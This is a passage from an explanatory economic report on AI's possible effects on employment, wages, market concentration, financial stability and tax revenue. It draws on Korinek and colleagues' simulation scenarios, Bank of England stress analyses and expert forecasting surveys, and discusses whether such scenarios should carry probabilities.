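In the full simulation, however, cognitive employment falls by only 3.9 percent. Korinek and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures, but their equations show where the difference comes from. The formula counts from 2024, while the simulated figure counts from mid-2026. With the mid-2026 inputs, the formula already gives a fall of about 0.5 percent. The formula also describes the economy after every move is complete and both groups earn the same wage. In the simulation, people are still moving in 2030. Other occupations have grown by only 4.6 percent, and lower relative pay lets firms keep some cognitive workers they would otherwise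 have shed. (The exact version of the formula gives a fall of 4.8 percent, so this delay accounts for about 0.4 points.)

The result is sensitive to the new-task ratio. In the substantial scenario, raising that ratio from 0 to 1 and changing nothing else reduces the fall in cognitive employment from 5.8 percent to 0.4 percent. Historical data don't point to a single value. By one estimate that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks roughly equaled automated ones in number between 1947 and 1987 but were only about half as numerous over the next thirty years.

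Some economists who read a draft questioned whether the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Under the formula, cognitive occupations grow when the sum is negative. The sum is slightly negative if, for example, AI automates only a quarter of the work it does, one new task appears for every two automated, and σ is 1.5 (published estimates fall on both sides of 1).

### Finding another job

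In normal times, about 0.63 percent of workers in cognitive occupations and 1.40 percent of workers in other occupations quit each month. In the model, a firm with more cognitive staff than it wants stops replacing people who quit, and it lays people off only if quits don't reduce its staff fast enough. Each month, employers in growing occupations post vacancies for a tenth of their shortfall of workers in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one.

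Changing occupation is hard, so a cognitive worker who looks for a job outside cognitive work counts as only a fraction of an applicant who already works there. This fraction is estimated at 0.17 from American data for 2010 to 2019. In those years, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals. Among other unemployed workers who found a job, 11 percent moved into cognitive work.

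The modest scenario keeps the fraction at 0.17. The other two lower it to 0.08 and 0.04, on the grounds that crossing will be harder when many people try it at once. Under the conversion the team used for its public survey, the three values correspond to job searches of about 3, 6 and 13 months, while the median respondent expected 8. Nobody can estimate the fraction precisely yet because AI has not displaced enough workers to provide the data.

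### Employment and pay in 2030

The model gives the following results for the start of 2030. Pay is relative to the no-AI path.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
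| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations | – | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |

Few people would notice the modest scenario's effect in employment statistics. The substantial scenario also affects jobs less than its effect on GDP might suggest. A chart on Anthropic's web page, whose numbers match this scenario, implies that 25 of every 1,000 workers leave cognitive work by 2030. Of these, 18 have moved to other occupations and 7 still need to.

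In the extreme scenario, about 130 of every 1,000 workers leave cognitive work, and only about 50 of them have found other jobs by 2030. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, higher than the US annual peaks after the 2008 financial crisis (just under 10 percent) and during the pandemic (about 8 percent). The real figure would probably be higher, because the model leaves out the effect of job losses on spending.

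Total wages hardly change in the extreme scenario, but the ministry could still lose revenue because most of it comes from office workers. Their total pay falls by almost a third, and the offsetting increase goes to occupations that the ministry may tax at lower rates. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

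Less powerful AI could be worse for total wages than more powerful AI. Korinek and colleagues also tested a case that combined two of their scenarios. It took AI capability, adoption and gain per task from the substantial scenario, and the automation share, slow job searches and lack of new tasks from the extreme scenario. It also assumed that capital was scarce. GDP rose by 7.2 percent, but labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of all wages. Protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the GDP gain. A ministry that tested its tax plan only against the three published scenarios would miss this case.

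### How fast wages adjust

When firms want less cognitive labour, either pay falls to the level at which they would keep everyone, or it stays higher and they cut jobs. The model sets the balance between these outcomes with a rigidity value, which is the share of the gap between actual pay and that level that remains after a year. Pay adjusts at once if the value is 0, but takes about seven years to close half the gap if it is 0.9.

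There is no agreed value for wage rigidity. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests about 0.9, but pay for new hires is much more flexible. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5, partly because wages have tended to fall in large shocks, and also tested other values.

| Extreme scenario in 2030, by rigidity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage in cognitive occupations, against the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
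| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

AI is equally capable and equally widespread in all four columns. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers take a 42 percent pay cut and nearly all keep their jobs. With very rigid wages, those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI, but almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed. Wage rigidity matters much less in the substantial scenario, where raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases unemployment among cognitive workers only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

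Rigidity has surprisingly little effect on total wages. Calculated as average pay times employment, they are about 2 percent above the no-AI path in the flexible case and between 1 and 2 percent below it in the most rigid one. The difference for the ministry would be in spending, because it would have to support about five times as many unemployed people.

The flexible case is hard to believe as it stands, because many people would stop working before accepting a 42 percent pay cut. The model does not allow for people leaving the labour force because of AI. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, however, participants in the IMF workshop expected discouraged workers to give up and leave the labour force. People who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a low unemployment rate could coexist with a large loss of jobs.

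### What employment data show so far

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed these records up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. An earlier version of the paper (2025) put the relative decline at 16 percent and found it mostly in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it.

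Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), that AI replaces the book-learning of formal education more easily than the know-how that comes with experience. Graduates have plenty of book-learning but little experience. A simpler explanation, based on the quit rates in Korinek and colleagues' model, could also apply. A firm that loses more than 7 percent of its staff a year through quits can shrink considerably by hiring less, without dismissing anyone. Reduced hiring would affect people looking for their first job before anyone else.

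Other researchers dispute how much of this is an absolute fall and how much of it AI caused. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the change for young workers in exposed jobs with the change for those in other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. This gives a relative decline of roughly 12 percent in the national household survey, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. To see how both can be true, suppose young employment stays flat in exposed jobs and grows 6 percent elsewhere, while older employment grows 4 percent in exposed jobs and shrinks 2 percent elsewhere. The relative decline is then 12 points, but the absolute number of young workers in exposed jobs, which is what the ministry's revenue depends on, is unchanged.

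Timing also makes it difficult to attribute employment changes to generative AI. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) traces employment in American cognitive occupations back to 2012. Occupations with a larger share of "execution" tasks were already growing more slowly before the pandemic, and so before generative AI. The author concludes that the data show when the change happened, but not whether AI caused it.

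Some studies find little effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Chandar, who found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the household survey. It also cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment in Denmark.

Better data would not resolve every difficulty in estimating AI's effects on jobs and wages. Lee (2026) notes in *Position* that firms adopt AI where they expect it to benefit them most, and that a labour shortage can itself lead them to invest in AI. Simply comparing adopters with other firms therefore can't separate cause from effect. Official statistics also arrive late and contain little detail about tasks.

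There is fairly good evidence that young Americans in exposed occupations have fallen behind other workers, since payroll records and the household survey both show it. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay, which fits the rigid end of the wage test. But a firm that only hires fewer graduates doesn't need to cut anyone's pay, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen if a fifth of cognitive jobs disappeared.

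None of these findings rules out any of the three scenarios. Even on the substantial path, the formula implies that AI would have reduced cognitive employment by only about half a percent by mid-2026, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. A large effect on young workers is also compatible with a small effect on total employment. For example, if 22- to 25-year-olds made up 8 percent of an occupation, a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower its employment by about 1.5 percent.

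### Age, skill, region and lasting losses

The model can't reproduce the pattern among young workers because it doesn't include workers' ages. It divides new entrants among the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to the size of each.

Participants in the IMF workshop used their judgement to fill some of this gap. They expected job protection to favour older workers over younger ones if AI spreads slowly, but also thought younger workers might adapt more easily to jobs that involve AI. They did not quantify either expectation, but the payroll data so far are consistent with the first.

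Skill matters within occupations too. According to research by Autor and Thompson, which Barhoumi and colleagues summarise, automation's effect on jobs and wages depends on how much expertise the automated part of a job needs. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job, and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software takes over a part that needs little expertise. The remaining work is harder, so fewer people do it and they earn more. Neither effect can appear in Korinek and colleagues' model, because everyone in a group earns the same wage.

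Workshop participants expected robots to displace routine physical jobs if AI spreads fast, which would threaten the pay rises outside cognitive work. In a model presented there, wages could rise at first and then fall even without robots, as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs with a fixed amount of equipment. Participants also doubted that retraining would fully offset the growth in inequality, because the occupations people retrain for may also be shrinking.

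The model has no regions, so it treats every vacancy as equally open to workers anywhere in the country. Workshop participants expected cities with AI infrastructure and innovation hubs to attract capital and talent while other areas fell further behind. An office worker in a declining town might then have to move as well as change occupation, and local tax revenue could collapse even if the national total did not.

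The model is least realistic about people who lose a job and find another. In the model, they immediately earn the full wage of their new group, which in the extreme scenario is about 50 percent more than their former colleagues earn. Past studies cited by Korinek and colleagues found that displaced workers lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay when they found new work, and those who changed occupation lost the most. If everyone who changed groups in the extreme scenario earned 15 percent less than on the no-AI path, total wages would be about 2 percent below that path instead of slightly above it.

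## Assessing market concentration and financial risk

If AI moves income from workers to companies, a finance ministry could try to replace the lost wage tax by taxing the companies. How well that works depends on which companies earn the money and where they are. This is a question of market structure, meaning how many firms compete and how much power each has over prices. Scenarios need to describe market structure separately for AI suppliers, the firms that use AI and the countries involved, because it can differ between them. For example, two companies might supply all the AI that thousands of accountancy firms use to undercut each other.

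### Suppliers of models and chips

Computing power is probably the strongest force towards concentration among suppliers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Much of it comes from five "hyperscalers", the technology companies with the largest data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2025, analysts expected these five to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By the July 2026 edition of the report, that forecast had risen to over $1 trillion.

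Few newcomers can raise such sums. Barhoumi and colleagues add that developers need proprietary datasets and specialised hardware, which also favours companies that already have them. A few highly specialised companies, many of them in East Asia, dominate chip production.

Competition comes mainly from models that are slightly behind the best ones and much cheaper. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, telling MPs in July that the leading models last only two or three months before something more powerful replaces them. Bailey expected open versions to follow and thought China was only some months behind. Such a short lead limits how long a developer can charge extra for the best model, but it also forces every developer to keep paying to develop the next one, which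 may drive out all but the richest.

The Government Office for Science expects models less advanced than the frontier to become cheap and widely available by 2030, even if a few companies keep their lead. The number of frontier developers may therefore matter less to the ministry than how much of the economy's work needs a frontier model. If last year's model is good enough for bookkeeping, the leading developers won't earn much from bookkeeping.

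### Firms that use AI

Among firms that use AI, scale and data again help the leaders. Barhoumi and colleagues expect firms that use AI intensively to collect most of the gains, a pattern they call "winner-take-most". Adoption is already uneven. About one in four UK firms use AI, compared with more than 75 percent of UK financial firms, according to *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary report by the law firm A&O Shearman. Within the financial sector, adoption is highest among insurers and international banks.

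AI could also help small firms catch up. In two of the UK scenarios, it gives everyone access to skills such as coding, legal drafting and financial modelling, which a small firm might otherwise have to hire for. In those scenarios, new firms built around AI then take customers from slower rivals. Whether markets where firms use AI become more or less competitive probably depends on what held small firms back. AI helps a two-person consultancy much more if it lacked a programmer than if it lacked ten years of customer data.

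### Countries

The United States is home to most of the major suppliers, so it stands to receive much of the profit. Participants in the IMF workshop also expected investors to favour countries with reliable energy, clear rules and good access to data. They thought robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries, which would take away the export industries that many poorer countries have used to develop.

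China is the main source of competition at this level. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight models. Countries without leading developers of their own can now choose between suppliers, though switching may only make them dependent on a different one.

Building data centres at home solves only part of the problem. The UK has more planned than any other European country, according to the Bank of England, and they would bring in investment. But when a British data centre runs an American company's model, part of the customer's payment still goes to the United States.

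### Who gains in two UK scenarios

The Government Office for Science explores opposite market structures in "Open Frontier" and "Transformation Economy".

| In 2030 | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading suppliers | Many US, European and Chinese companies | Two US companies with nearly all the market |
| Open-weight models | Close to the best closed ones | About 18 months behind |
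| Owners of AI companies | Lose money when valuations fall in 2028 | Collect much of the profit |
| UK firms using AI | Adapt cheap models to their own needs | Gain if they adopt fast; software sellers and other intermediaries often collapse |
| Displaced workers | Generally find new jobs, often at much lower pay | Only half find new jobs |
| UK dependence | Less on the US, but Chinese systems set standards in most regions | More on the US |

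In "Open Frontier", the gains go mainly to the firms that use AI and, through lower prices, to their customers. Most firms don't need the leading closed models, so the developers of those models can't charge much. China gains influence because its systems become the usual choice outside the United States and Europe.

AI is also affordable for most purposes in "Transformation Economy", and using it costs much less than employing a worker. The UK still does badly. Profits from finance and professional services go abroad, partly to the American developers. High energy prices and planning limits also hold back British data centres, so firms rent computing power elsewhere in Europe. Unemployment and lower pay reduce spending so much that they cancel almost all the growth expected from AI. The ministry collects less wage tax just as welfare costs go up.

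AI is much less capable in "Open Frontier" than in "Transformation Economy", and firms use less of it, so the two scenarios would differ even with the same suppliers. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that open models protect a country from these losses. A fairer test would rewrite "Transformation Economy" with open models three months behind the leaders, roughly today's gap, and change nothing else. Firms would still replace workers and the ministry would still lose wage tax, but more of the savings would stay with British firms and their customers, where the ministry could tax them.

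The IMF workshop can't show whether AI will concentrate the market either, because its "runaway diffusion" scenario assumes a few powerful AI firms, just as it assumes job losses.

### What competitive models miss

Economic models often assume perfect competition, in which sellers undercut each other until the price only just covers costs and a normal return on capital. Hulten's theorem, the basis of most of the published productivity estimates, relies on this assumption. Korinek and colleagues' model divides income between workers and owners of capital, with no separate share for profits from market power. Such models can estimate how much AI saves, but not how suppliers and users would divide the savings.

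An example with invented figures shows what difference this makes. A British firm pays a clerk £40,000 a year. A leading AI model could do the same job, and running it would cost the supplier £5,000, so the possible saving is £35,000. The most the supplier can charge is

highest price = cost of the best alternative + value of any extra quality

Suppose an open-weight model could do the work for £6,000, and the leading model's better work is worth another £2,000 to the firm. The leading model's supplier can then charge no more than £8,000. At that price, it makes £3,000 and the firm saves £32,000. If no open model can do the job, the best alternative is the clerk, and the limit rises to £40,000. A supplier that charged half of that would make £15,000 and save the firm £20,000.

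In both cases the total saving is £35,000 and the ministry loses the tax on the clerk's wages, but the cases differ in how much it could recover by taxing profits. If the firm buys the service directly from abroad, the payment is an import and adds nothing to UK GDP. If the supplier sells through a British subsidiary, the subsidiary's profit counts towards GDP, and the ministry can tax whatever profit it reports before the rest goes to foreign owners. National income, which leaves out profits that belong to foreigners, is therefore a better guide for the ministry than GDP.

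An economic model that could answer the question would need to let suppliers set their own prices, up to a limit that depends on how far behind the next-best AI model is. It would also need to include the cost of training and the countries where the owners live and pay tax. A developer that charged only the running cost would never recover the billions it had spent on building its AI model, so perfect competition is an odd assumption for the frontier. Without such an economic model, the ministry can at least add assumptions to each scenario by hand about how far suppliers' prices exceed their costs and what share of the profits goes abroad.

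### The call for AI stress tests

Investors have already paid for many of AI's expected profits, through share prices and loans. AI companies now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, compared with a quarter in 2022. If the profits don't arrive, or if they go to somebody else, the losses could spread well beyond the technology industry.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, British MPs on the Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests so that financial firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI. The MPs accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach, according to Arab News' *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

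The MPs were also worried about concentration among suppliers, since British financial firms rely heavily on a few American technology companies. They wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee them directly. By July, the first four companies were due to come under the regime.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the charge of a wait-and-see approach but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for AI. The Bank was already using scenarios to study the range of plausible outcomes for the economy and financial markets. It would use them to check that its wider stress tests covered enough possibilities, and it was working to include AI in its tests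 of cyber attacks. It was also studying whether AI agents that trade in financial markets might all sell at once and deepen a crash.

Breeden did not promise the separate AI stress test that the MPs had asked for. The Bank's approach is defensible, because banks need enough capital to survive a recession whatever causes it. But a general test may not show banks which of their borrowers AI threatens, and those could differ from the borrowers that suffer in an ordinary recession.

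### The Bank's hypothetical crash

The Bank's July report contains a scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and less profitable than they had thought. It starts in the United States and makes these assumptions:

- The whole US share market falls by 45 percent over six quarters.
- Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, rise by 350 basis points, or 3.5 percentage points.
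- The dollar loses value and does not recover.

The first assumption is more severe than it may look because it applies to the whole market. With AI companies making up half of the S&P 500, if the other half fell 20 percent, AI shares would have to fall about 70 percent to produce the assumed decline.

The shock reaches Britain mostly through finance. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, and the Bank attributes about 50 percent of the effect to credit spreads (roughly 1.1 points) and 36 percent to share prices (roughly 0.8 points). The Bank does not break down the remaining 0.3 points, but the weaker dollar would make British exports more expensive for Americans.

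Few of the big AI companies have their shares listed in London, but the Bank's figures suggest that this does little to protect the country. If a British manufacturer that has never used AI wanted to borrow £10 million for a new factory, a rise of 3.5 points in its interest rate would cost it £350,000 a year, which may be enough for it to cancel the project. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that UK growth had averaged about 1.5 percent a year for the past 17 years, so 2.2 points is about a year and a half of growth.

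The Bank concluded that UK banks could cope, because they had come through its stress tests of 2024 and 2025, which covered economic damage on this scale. It also judged that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten financial stability directly.

This is fairly reassuring about the banks but less so about public finances. In the scenario, government debt rises relative to GDP, yet investors keep trading British and American government bonds normally. The Bank acknowledges that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. Its analysis also leaves AI's effects on the labour market for later work, so the ministry itself would have to add any job losses from automation.

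Borrowed money could make a real crash worse than the one in the scenario. Hedge funds' borrowing from banks to buy shares grew by around 40 percent in a year, and funds that have borrowed may have to sell quickly when prices fall. AI companies are also borrowing much more. The hyperscalers accounted for only 3 percent of outstanding US investment-grade debt, the safer kind of company debt, at the end of 2025, but they issued over 15 percent of the new investment-grade debt in 2026 up to early May.

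Some of these loans may outlast the assets they finance. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years and has financed data centre buildings, which lose value if they can't support the latest chips. Stephen Blyth, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the borrowing would make a burst bubble more damaging, but that it was hard to say how likely one was.

The borrowing has continued since July. By 1 October, companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026). The Bank of England's November estimate, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), covers only the hyperscalers' bonds. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, which is more than double the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade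 companies.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy its chips. Both companies then look healthy as long as the money keeps moving, but trouble at one soon spreads to the other. Investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings since July, with limited effects on other markets. This is encouraging, but a 45 percent fall would test those markets much more severely.

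### Losses when AI succeeds

In the Bank's scenario, AI disappoints investors, but they can lose money even if the technology works. For example, a company whose debt falls due in 2028 can't repay it with profits that arrive in 2031. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* reports that Bailey, in remarks published on 9 November, named late profits, overvalued returns and weaker public trust as dangers.

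Competition is another danger. Bailey told MPs in July that investors had priced every AI company to win, although no earlier technology had made winners of all its companies, and recalled that Netscape led the browser market before Google. Better AI from one company can also reduce the value of others. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's January 2025 model lowered the share prices of many companies further down the supply chain by raising doubts about how much computing power AI would need. The effect is larger in "Open Frontier", where cheap open models bring down the leading developers' valuations and set off a wider fall in the markets. The developers' investors lose money, but firms that use AI benefit from the low prices.

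If AI succeeds, it can also ruin borrowers in other industries. Early in 2026, news of rapid progress in AI contributed to a sell-off in software shares, because investors feared that AI would replace the companies' products. Breeden noted that private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders to companies, had increasingly lent to software companies. Concern grew about the quality and value of those loans.

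Participants in the IMF workshop expected that, if AI spreads very fast, large job losses would lead more households to default on their debts and strain banks that lend heavily to consumers. Those banks might then lend less to everyone else.

| What happens | Who loses first | How the losses spread |
|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints, or its profits come late | Investors in AI companies and their lenders | Credit becomes expensive and other firms invest less |
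| AI works, but cheap rivals undercut the leaders | The leading developers, chipmakers and data centre owners | Lenders hold loans against data centres that have lost value |
| AI works and replaces other products | Software companies and similar businesses | Private credit funds lose money on their loans |
| AI works and replaces workers | Households with debts | Banks lose money and lend less |

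Cheap, capable AI models could hurt a bank that lends to both data centres and software companies, by making expensive data centres less valuable and software easier to replace. In other scenarios the two risks might offset each other, because disappointing AI should hurt the data centres and help the software companies, while successful AI should do the opposite. The Bank of England warns that financial firms may not know how exposed they are to AI, since so much of the lending is indirect.

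The ministry would be worst off in the last row of the table, because it would lose wage tax while banks were also in trouble. The UK scenarios don't cover this combination very well, because they include a market crash only in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", where AI progress slows. The ministry could add the Bank's rise in credit spreads to "Transformation Economy" and test whether the government could still afford the welfare payments. It should not count on cheap borrowing to cover the gap, since interest rates may rise before the growth from AI arrives.

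## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The finance ministry now has several scenarios with figures for growth, jobs and financial losses, and the minister will probably ask which is most likely. Neither the UK Government Office for Science nor Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic assign probabilities to their scenarios. There are good reasons for leaving probabilities out, but also for wanting them.

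### Reasons to leave probabilities out

A probability can look more exact than it is. If a report gives a scenario a 14 percent chance, readers may treat the figure like an insurer's estimate of fire risk, though it may only be an average of experts' guesses. The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Officials may then multiply the probability by the loss expected in that scenario and put the result in a budget, where nobody can see how uncertain the probability was.

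When scenarios carry probabilities, people are also tempted to plan for the most likely one and ignore the rest. In a set of five, the most likely scenario might have a 35 percent chance, so a ministry that planned only for that one would probably be planning for the wrong future.

A more basic difficulty is that a scenario is one point in a continuum of possible futures. If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. With fifty such details it is practically zero, yet experiments have found that added detail tends to make a story seem more likely. A useful probability therefore has to cover a range of futures, usually those that resemble one scenario more than any other in the set. But the size of that range depends on which other scenarios are in the set. If the UK team added a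 sixth scenario similar to "Augmented Growth", the original's probability would fall even though nothing in the world had changed.

The UK scenarios leave out new British policy, so a probability for "Take-Off" would apply only if the government introduced none.

Finally, a published probability can affect the outcome it predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses this effect. For example, if a finance ministry announced a 40 percent chance of mass unemployment, worried households might cut their spending, and some people might lose their jobs as a result.

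### Reasons to include them

The main argument for probabilities is that decisions imply them anyway. Suppose a tax reform would cost the ministry £1 billion now, save it £8 billion if AI progressed rapidly, and save nothing otherwise. On average, the reform pays for itself if

probability of rapid progress × £8 billion > £1 billion

so the probability has to be above 12.5 percent. A ministry that rejects the reform on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it never discusses the number. Some decision rules need no probabilities, but a ministry that never considers likelihood could spend as much on a remote danger as on a probable one.

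If scenario writers don't assign probabilities, readers will supply their own. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) called growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and thought 4 to 5 percent was a more reasonable baseline. They noted that growth in Anthropic's model reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario, so in effect they gave that scenario a very low probability.

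Nobody can score a set of scenarios without probabilities, because one of them will always be closest to what happened. With numerical forecasts, people can measure the errors and learn from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and skilled forecasters underestimated AI progress on three well-known tests. Nobody could have established this if the forecasters had offered only narratives.

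The objections to assigning probabilities are stronger for detailed stories than for events that someone can check, such as growth above 5 percent in 2029. A ministry could leave its stories without probabilities and still ask for probabilities of the outcomes that matter most to its budget.

### A survey with weights

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, assigned probabilities to broad levels of AI capability and asked separately how the economy would perform at each level. The team came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed five groups about the US economy: 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.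 Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

It asked three kinds of question:

- Unconditional forecasts are people's best estimates with everything taken into account.
- Conditional forecasts are estimates on the assumption that a stated scenario occurs. Respondents gave these for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, along with a probability for each scenario.
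- Policy questions covered the likely effects of six proposals, including retraining and a universal basic income, and whether respondents supported them. Economists expected retraining to raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point overall, and by a full point under rapid progress.

The scenarios describe what AI can do but do not specify how widely it is adopted. A capability counts only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than a professional did in 2025.

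| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a good PhD student; people make the breakthroughs | Runs labs, with human assistants, that quickly improve things like solar cells | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
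| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need ordinary editing | Prize-quality novels |
| Running things | One-hour tasks with clear instructions | Projects lasting several days, with suppliers and budgets | Whole companies, as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do housework anywhere and the full range of advanced factory work |

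The next table combines the two groups of AI experts, as the paper generally does. It shows average probabilities and median forecasts. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
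| Probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Rapid: annual growth, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Rapid: participation in 2050 | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Rapid: wealth held by the top tenth in 2050 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

For comparison, participation was 62.6 percent in early 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023. Participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, and the top tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers. So economists expect large changes from rapid progress, but growth far below the 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

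Much of the fall in participation would happen without rapid AI progress. Under slow progress, economists expect participation to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is about 11 million people out of 270 million, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

In 2030 anyone will be able to score the economists' probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the result, which is 1 for the scenario that occurred and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. The economists' average probabilities will score 0.45 if progress is moderate, 0.62 if it is slow and 1.11 if it is rapid. Equal probabilities of one third would score 0.67 whichever scenario occurred.

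The same weights show why false precision is a worry. The economists' average probability of 14 percent for rapid progress would justify the ministry's £1 billion tax reform, but their median of 10 percent would not.

### Combining conditional forecasts

The law of total probability links conditional and unconditional forecasts. For any event,

P(event) = P(slow) × P(event | slow) + P(moderate) × P(event | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(event | rapid)

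The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert gave advanced economies a one-in-ten chance of growing at least 10 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. If rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, it adds 1.4 percentage points (0.14 × 0.10) to the overall probability of such growth.

Averages combine in the same way. With the economists' median forecasts of growth for 2025 to 2029, the sum is

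0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

Their unconditional forecast was 2.5 percent, so the two match almost exactly. The table repeats the test for other outcomes.

| Economists' medians | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
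| Participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Top tenth's share of wealth in 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

Most of the forecasts are consistent with each other, but those in the last row are less so. This doesn't show that the economists contradicted themselves, because the law applies to averages and the published forecasts are medians. For example, someone who sees a 60 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 40 percent chance of 8 percent growth expects 4.4 percent on average, but their median forecast is 2 percent.

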